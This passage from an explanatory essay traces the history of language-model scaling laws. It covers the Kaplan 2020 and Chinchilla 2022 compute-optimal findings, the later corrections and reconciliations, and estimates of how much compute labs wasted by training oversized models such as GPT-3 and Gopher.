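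Better evidence would be a proposal for a large run that managers rejected because they could not release the result, or a budget that rose when a lab relaxed its rules on release. Turc, Irving and David Luan have all discussed how their labs handled large models, but none described such a case. Brin regretted that Google had underinvested in compute and had been afraid to show chatbots to the public, but he did not say that one had caused the other.

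Insiders more often cite disbelief in scaling than caution. Rethink Priorities found that Google and DeepMind hadn't realized how useful large language models would be, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they held back out of caution. Leahy didn't think caution had kept models small before GPT-3. He told Shevlane that researchers had considered scaling silly, and that this had been a great thing because it slowed progress.

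## The 2022 finding that large models had too little data

Disbelief and caution affected how much compute labs were willing to use. But the labs that did train large models after GPT-3 wasted some of their compute by making the models too big for the amount of training text. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed this in March 2022 in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*.

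Like Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI in 2020, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind asked how a lab should divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more text. They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Most had more than 500 million parameters, whereas many of OpenAI's had fewer than 100 million.

### Three estimates of the best size

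The DeepMind team first compared training curves. They trained each size of model four times, with the longest run 16 times as long as the shortest. At each of 1,500 compute levels, they found which run had reached the lowest loss, and noted its size and the number of tokens it had processed.

They also fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and trained models of many sizes at each. With a fixed budget, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. When they plotted final loss against model size, each budget produced a valley, with the best size at the bottom. Loss was higher for smaller models because they were too small to learn much from their text, and higher for larger models because they had seen too little of it.

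Finally, they fitted a formula to the final losses from both sets of runs:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that would remain with a perfect model and unlimited text. The second term is the penalty for limited model size, and the third is for limited data. Anyone can use the fitted formula to calculate which combination of parameters and tokens reaches a given loss with the least compute.

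| Method | Model size grows as compute to the power | Tokens grow as compute to the power |
|---|---|---|
| Training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

All three methods indicate that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. A lab with ten times the compute should train a model about three times as large on about three times as many tokens.

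DeepMind's analyses of training curves and fixed compute budgets put the best ratio at about 20 training tokens per parameter, while GPT-3 had 1.7. At that ratio, the rule C = 6ND, where N is parameters and D is tokens, becomes C = 120 × N², so GPT-3's compute would have suited a model with about 51 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. OpenAI's 2020 formula had given about 500 billion parameters for the same budget. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters were about a third of that figure and 3.4 times DeepMind's. By DeepMind's estimates, a model of GPT-3's size needed about 4 trillion tokens and 12 to 14 times as much compute as GPT-3 used.

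### Chinchilla against Gopher

DeepMind tested the prediction at full scale by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It had trained Gopher, which had four times as many parameters, on only 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues treat the two compute budgets as equal, though by the 6ND rule Chinchilla used about 17 percent more.

| Test | Task | Gopher | Chinchilla |
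|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 60.0 | 67.6 |
| BIG-bench | 62 varied tasks | 54.4 | 65.1 |
| RACE-h | High school reading questions | 71.6 | 82.3 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions, with five solved examples | 63.6 | 73.2 |
| LAMBADA | Guess the last word of a passage | 74.5 | 77.4 |
| HellaSwag | Choose the likeliest continuation | 79.2 | 80.8 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical reasoning | 81.8 | 81.8 |

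Chinchilla improved on Gopher most in tests of knowledge and reading, and hardly at all in some tests of common sense. On MMLU, it beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects. GPT-3 had scored 43.9 on MMLU, and a group of 73 forecasters had expected the best model to reach 63.4 by June 2023. Chinchilla passed that more than a year early. It did slightly better than Megatron-Turing NLG on most tests where both had scores, with less than a seventh of the parameters. Because Chinchilla is smaller than Gopher, it takes about a quarter of the compute to run.

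Chinchilla and Gopher differed in more than the amount of training data. For Chinchilla, DeepMind had also changed the training algorithm, kept a more precise copy of the parameters, and adjusted the tokenizer and the mix of text. In a trial with a 680-million-parameter model, the new algorithm and the more precise copy clearly lowered the loss, so part of Chinchilla's lead came from these two changes. Chinchilla was also trained on more text than Gopher and was more likely to have seen some of the test material. But the results of hundreds of smaller runs agree with the large comparison, so these differences are unlikely to explain the whole lead.

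### What the mistake cost

The formula gives an estimate of how much compute a lab wasted by training too large a model. Hoffmann and colleagues print it as

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

For GPT-3, this gives 1.69 + 0.061 + 0.251, or about 2.00. The penalty for limited data is four times the penalty for limited size, so more text would have helped much more than more parameters. The cheapest way to reach the same loss is to train a model with 15 billion parameters on 1.18 trillion tokens. Its penalties are 0.141 for size and 0.171 for data, which add up to the same total. The training takes

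6 × (1.5 × 10^10) × (1.18 × 10^12) = 1.06 × 10^23 FLOP

or 34 percent of GPT-3's compute.

That figure exaggerates the saving, partly because of rounding. DeepMind's unrounded exponent for data was 0.2849, and rounding it to 0.28 raises the data penalty by about 13 percent for a dataset of 100 billion tokens. With the unrounded values, a lab would have needed 42 percent of GPT-3's compute.

The fit itself was also faulty, as Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, showed. The four researchers, from Epoch AI, recovered the results of 245 runs from a chart in the DeepMind paper by reading the position and color of each dot. DeepMind's formula implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted both its other methods and the ratio it had used for Chinchilla. One of DeepMind's lead researchers confirmed the cause. The team's fitting program had averaged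 the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, and the resulting numbers were so small that the program stopped before it reached the best fit. When Besiroglu and colleagues let the fit finish, using 240 of the runs, they got

loss = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

which agrees with the ratio of about 20.

| Version of the formula | Cheapest model with GPT-3's loss (parameters) | Tokens | Share of GPT-3's compute |
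|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | 15 billion | 1.18 trillion | 34% |
| Unrounded | 20 billion | 1.06 trillion | 42% |
| Corrected | 41 billion | 0.78 trillion | 61% |

The corrected figure is the best of the three, and it makes the mistake look less expensive. If GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, as Ben Cottier estimates, OpenAI wasted a little under $5 million of that. Because of its extra size, GPT-3 also used about four times as much compute to generate each token as the 41-billion-parameter model would have.

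Other labs made the same mistake, and some made it on a larger scale. The last column uses the corrected formula.

| Model | Parameters (billion) | Tokens (billion) | Tokens per parameter | Share of its compute needed for the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 | 300 | 1.7 | 61% |
| Gopher | 280 | 300 | 1.1 | 50% |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 | 270 | 0.5 | 34% |
| PaLM | 540 | 780 | 1.4 | 58% |
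| Chinchilla | 70 | 1,400 | 20 | 100% |

Microsoft and Nvidia used 2.7 times as much compute to train Megatron-Turing NLG as was used for GPT-3. By this estimate, a model with a better balance of size and training data could have reached the same loss with slightly less compute than GPT-3 used.

These percentages are rough because all five models are much larger than the ones used to fit the formula. The formula may also understate the waste for Megatron-Turing NLG. Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter out of the fit, because those runs had unusually high losses that the formula could not match.

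### Why the 2020 advice was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the way OpenAI had set the learning rate, which controls how far each update changes the parameters. Engineers usually lower it gradually after a short warm-up, and a model does best if the decline ends at about the same time as the training. Kaplan and colleagues planned the decline for 250,000 updates, or about 130 billion tokens, and used losses from partway through these runs to judge how well a model would do on less text. Those losses were too high because the learning rate had not yet come down. In DeepMind's view, this made training on less text look less effective than it was and contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than data.

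Kaplan and colleagues had tried different learning rate schedules and called the choice "mostly irrelevant". But the test they plotted used a model with only 3 million parameters, and they were mainly concerned with models that had nearly finished improving. Their listed caveats included that they had not tried higher learning rates for runs that stopped early.

DeepMind showed that a badly matched schedule raises the loss, but not that it changes the best balance between size and data. In 2024 two teams tested that separately, and both found that the schedule explained little of the disagreement.

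Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the difference between the two laws to the token and position tables that Kaplan and colleagues had left out of their parameter counts. These tables make up a large part of a small model, so leaving them out made model size seem to grow faster than it did. By Pearce and Song's formula, a model with 1 million other parameters has nearly 6 million in total, and one with 10 million has about 20 million. The second model is ten times larger by OpenAI's count, but only three and a half times larger when the tables are included.

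To test this explanation, Pearce and Song started from DeepMind's formula, counted parameters OpenAI's way, and simulated models of the sizes OpenAI had used. The best model size now appeared to grow as the 0.74 power of compute, or 0.78 with the corrected formula, close to OpenAI's 0.73. When they then trained five tiny models, the exponent was 0.49 if they counted every parameter and 0.74 if they left out the embedding tables. Switching from OpenAI's kind of learning-rate schedule to DeepMind's raised the exponent only slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas DeepMind had expected it to fall.

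Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, repeated OpenAI's experiment more directly. They analyzed over 900 runs of models with 5 million to 901 million parameters and corrected one problem at a time. The table shows their results on a large collection of web text.

| Setup | Model size grows as compute to the power |
|---|---|
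| OpenAI's setup | 0.84 |
| Count the compute used by the last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate decline to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the batch size and learning rate for each model size, with no decline | 0.50 |

The starting figure is higher than 0.73 because OpenAI published that number after adjusting for batch size. Before the adjustment it had found 0.88.

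The last layer of a language model calculates a probability for every token in the vocabulary. OpenAI had left this calculation out of its compute estimates, so they were about 10 percent too low for larger models and about 90 percent too low for the smallest. OpenAI's learning-rate warm-up also lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, which for a small model can be longer than the ideal training run. Small models had to train past the warm-up, so they seemed to need more text than they did. Larger models did not have this problem, so the amount of text needed seemed to grow very slowly with compute.

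The last row of the table is the strongest evidence against DeepMind's explanation, because Porian and colleagues reproduced DeepMind's result without lowering the learning rate during training. Lowering it still produces better models, but it does not change the best balance between model size and data.

The two 2024 studies disagree about how much the counting mattered. Pearce and Song consider the counting, combined with the small size of OpenAI's models, the main cause. In the experiments by Porian and colleagues, it explains only a little over a third of the gap, and the warm-up and the tuning explain most of the rest. They point out that Pearce and Song did not identify the warm-up problem and so reproduced OpenAI's adjusted figure instead of the original one. Porian and colleagues' account is probably more complete, since they worked at about OpenAI's scale and used roughly a thousand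 times as much compute as Pearce and Song. *Agentic Large Language Models*, from 2026, still attributes the gap to OpenAI's use of models that had not finished training, although Porian's team also used unfinished runs and got DeepMind's answer.

All the problems that the 2024 studies identified were worst in small models and would have faded in larger ones. A lab that repeated OpenAI's measurements with models of several billion parameters would therefore probably have noticed that the advice was wrong.

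### Whether the ratio of 20 holds up

Later researchers have questioned DeepMind's result too. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that none of the sizes DeepMind listed for its 50 models matched the standard formula, with differences of up to 15 percent. The best ratio of training tokens to parameters was about 20 whichever sizes they used. When they deliberately multiplied all the sizes by the same factor, the best ratio changed but stayed constant across compute budgets. Adding or removing a fixed number of parameters was more serious because it made the best ratio rise or fall with compute. OpenAI's decision to leave out the token tables had caused a similar error.

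The exact ratio of tokens to parameters is less certain than the general finding. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that for runs above 10^26 FLOP, DeepMind's data is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. The best ratio also seems to depend on the text. DeepMind found that for computer code, model size should grow slightly faster than data, and the Chinese company DeepSeek found that better text favors larger models. *Skaling* (2026) presents an alternative formula that mostly predicts losses more accurately, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) cites new work on systematic biases in the fixed-budget method.

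None of this work supports a return to one or two tokens per parameter, and labs have since moved to much higher ratios. European Union regulators use as an example a 3.8-billion-parameter model trained on nearly 870 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that a ratio of 20 gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. Labs train smaller models for longer because they are cheaper to use.

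Under the corrected formula, a lab could match GPT-3's loss by training a model with 20.5 billion parameters on about 2 trillion tokens. That model would be half the size of the one that reaches the same loss with the least training compute. It would take 26 percent more compute to train but half as much to generate each token, so it would use less compute overall after generating about 1.2 trillion tokens. At the rate OpenAI's API was producing text in March 2021, that would take a little over six months.

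Kaplan and colleagues had mentioned this advantage in an appendix in 2020. They estimated that a model 40 percent smaller than the ideal size would need only 20 percent more training compute. A lab that followed their paper closely and expected many customers would therefore have had a reason to choose a smaller model, even if it accepted the mistaken formula.

### What Baidu's result implied

Kaplan and colleagues noted that their advice conflicted with Baidu's 2017 study, whose best word models grew in size only as the 0.7 power of the amount of text, but did not try to explain the conflict. The studies measured different things, so Baidu's result does not establish that it had the right answer five years before DeepMind. The table shows how much more data each rule implies for a model ten times larger.

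| Source | What the rule is for | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu, 2017 | Finding the best model for a fixed amount of text | 27 times as much |
| DeepMind, 2022 | Getting the lowest loss from a fixed amount of compute | 10 times |
| OpenAI, 2020 | Having enough text to avoid overfitting | 5.5 times |
| OpenAI, 2020 | Getting the lowest loss from a fixed amount of compute | 2.3 times |

Hestness and colleagues at Baidu fixed the amount of text and searched for the model that did best on it, without limiting compute. DeepMind instead assumed that a lab has plenty of text but limited compute. Baidu's rule therefore wasn't a guide to dividing a compute budget between model size and data, and a lab that used it as one would have increased the data even faster than DeepMind later recommended. The rule also came from experiments with recurrent networks.

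OpenAI's rule about overfitting is closer to Baidu's question. Overfitting happens when a model learns peculiarities of its training text that do not help it predict other text. Kaplan and colleagues measured how much data a model needs to keep this effect small, and warned that training on that amount was usually not the most efficient use of compute. Their answer differs greatly from Baidu's, and nobody seems to have established why. The type of network may have mattered, and so may the techniques for limiting overfitting, which Baidu switched off and OpenAI did not adjust.

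The Baidu result was therefore a reason to look into the question again, but it did not show that OpenAI was wrong. OpenAI's own paper contained a stronger warning. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that data had to grow as the 0.54 power of compute to avoid overfitting, but they advised growing the model as the 0.73 power. A lab that uses each piece of text once can't do both, because compute is proportional to parameters times tokens. The two exponents must therefore add up to 1, and these add up to 1.27. This was part of the contradiction that led the OpenAI team to expect their laws to fail at some larger scale. They did not suggest that the recommended models might already be too big, although 0.54 is close to the exponent for data that DeepMind later recommended.

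### Why the mistake lasted two years

A lab that trained one large model had no easy way to notice that it had used too little data. A model with GPT-3's compute and a good balance of size and data would have had a loss only 0.8 percent lower by the corrected formula, or 2.4 percent lower by the formula as DeepMind printed it. GPT-3 had also performed close to OpenAI's forecast, which made the scaling laws look reliable. OpenAI's seven smaller GPT-3 models all trained on the same 300 billion tokens as the largest, so comparing them could show the effect of model size but not of more data.

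Porian and colleagues found that OpenAI's follow-up study of images, video and mathematics had the same problems with the last layer and the warm-up, so it was not an independent check.

Labs also had practical reasons to prefer large models. A trillion tokens of good text was several times what any of these labs except Google had used to train a large dense model, and even DeepMind had to go through its collection of web pages about 1.2 times to train Chinchilla. Training on more text also takes more updates, which must run one after another. Chinchilla, which also used smaller batches, needed about nine times as many updates as Gopher. A lab with many chips and a tight deadline could reasonably waste some compute to finish sooner.

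These reasons don't explain why GPT-3, Jurassic-1, Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG all trained on almost the same number of tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute this to the influence of OpenAI's scaling laws and GPT-3's training setup. But Megatron-Turing NLG used 2.7 times GPT-3's compute, and by OpenAI's rule it should have trained on about 30 percent more tokens. Microsoft and Nvidia trained it on 10 percent fewer, so the shared figure looks more like a convention than the result of a calculation.

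Prestige may have contributed to the preference for larger models. Labs and journalists compared models by parameter count, so a 50-billion-parameter model would have looked like a step backwards from GPT-3, however good it was. DeepMind's researchers described the period as a race to train ever larger models. But there is no direct evidence that any lab knowingly chose a worse model because it had more parameters.

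The labs could have afforded to test OpenAI's scaling law. Hoffmann and colleagues ran one such test by training two models with 10^21 FLOP each. One had 4.74 billion parameters, close to the optimal size under OpenAI's law, and the other had 2.80 billion, close to the optimal size under their own analysis. The smaller model did better. Together, the two runs used about 0.6 percent of GPT-3's compute, which would cost about $76,000 at Cottier's price.

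But a single pair of runs might not have persuaded a skeptic. The corrected formula predicts a difference in loss of only about 0.01 nats between those two models, and Kaplan and colleagues had seen the loss vary by about 0.02 between runs that differed only in their random starting point. Training perhaps five sizes of model, each with DeepMind's largest fixed budget of 3 × 10^21 FLOP, would have been more convincing. Together, those runs would have taken about 5 percent of GPT-3's compute, much less than the 39 percent that a better balance between model size and data would have saved.

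OpenAI's original error was not inertia, because Kaplan and colleagues were measuring something new and published their caveats, and other researchers didn't work out exactly what had gone wrong until 2024. It is harder to excuse the several labs that then spent millions of dollars on models that followed GPT-3's example. None of them published a test of the rule before March 2022, even though a test would have cost far less than the compute it could save. This was mild inertia, since the waste was hard to see and more text was hard to collect. DeepMind has the best defense, because some of the researchers who had trained Gopher helped find the mistake and published it 15 months after Gopher's training ended.

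This inertia made the models of the labs that copied GPT-3 worse than they could have been. It did not delay large training runs, since those labs were, if anything, too ready to trust a scaling law. Epoch AI has found that training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the wasted compute equaled about four months of progress for GPT-3 and eight for Megatron-Turing NLG.
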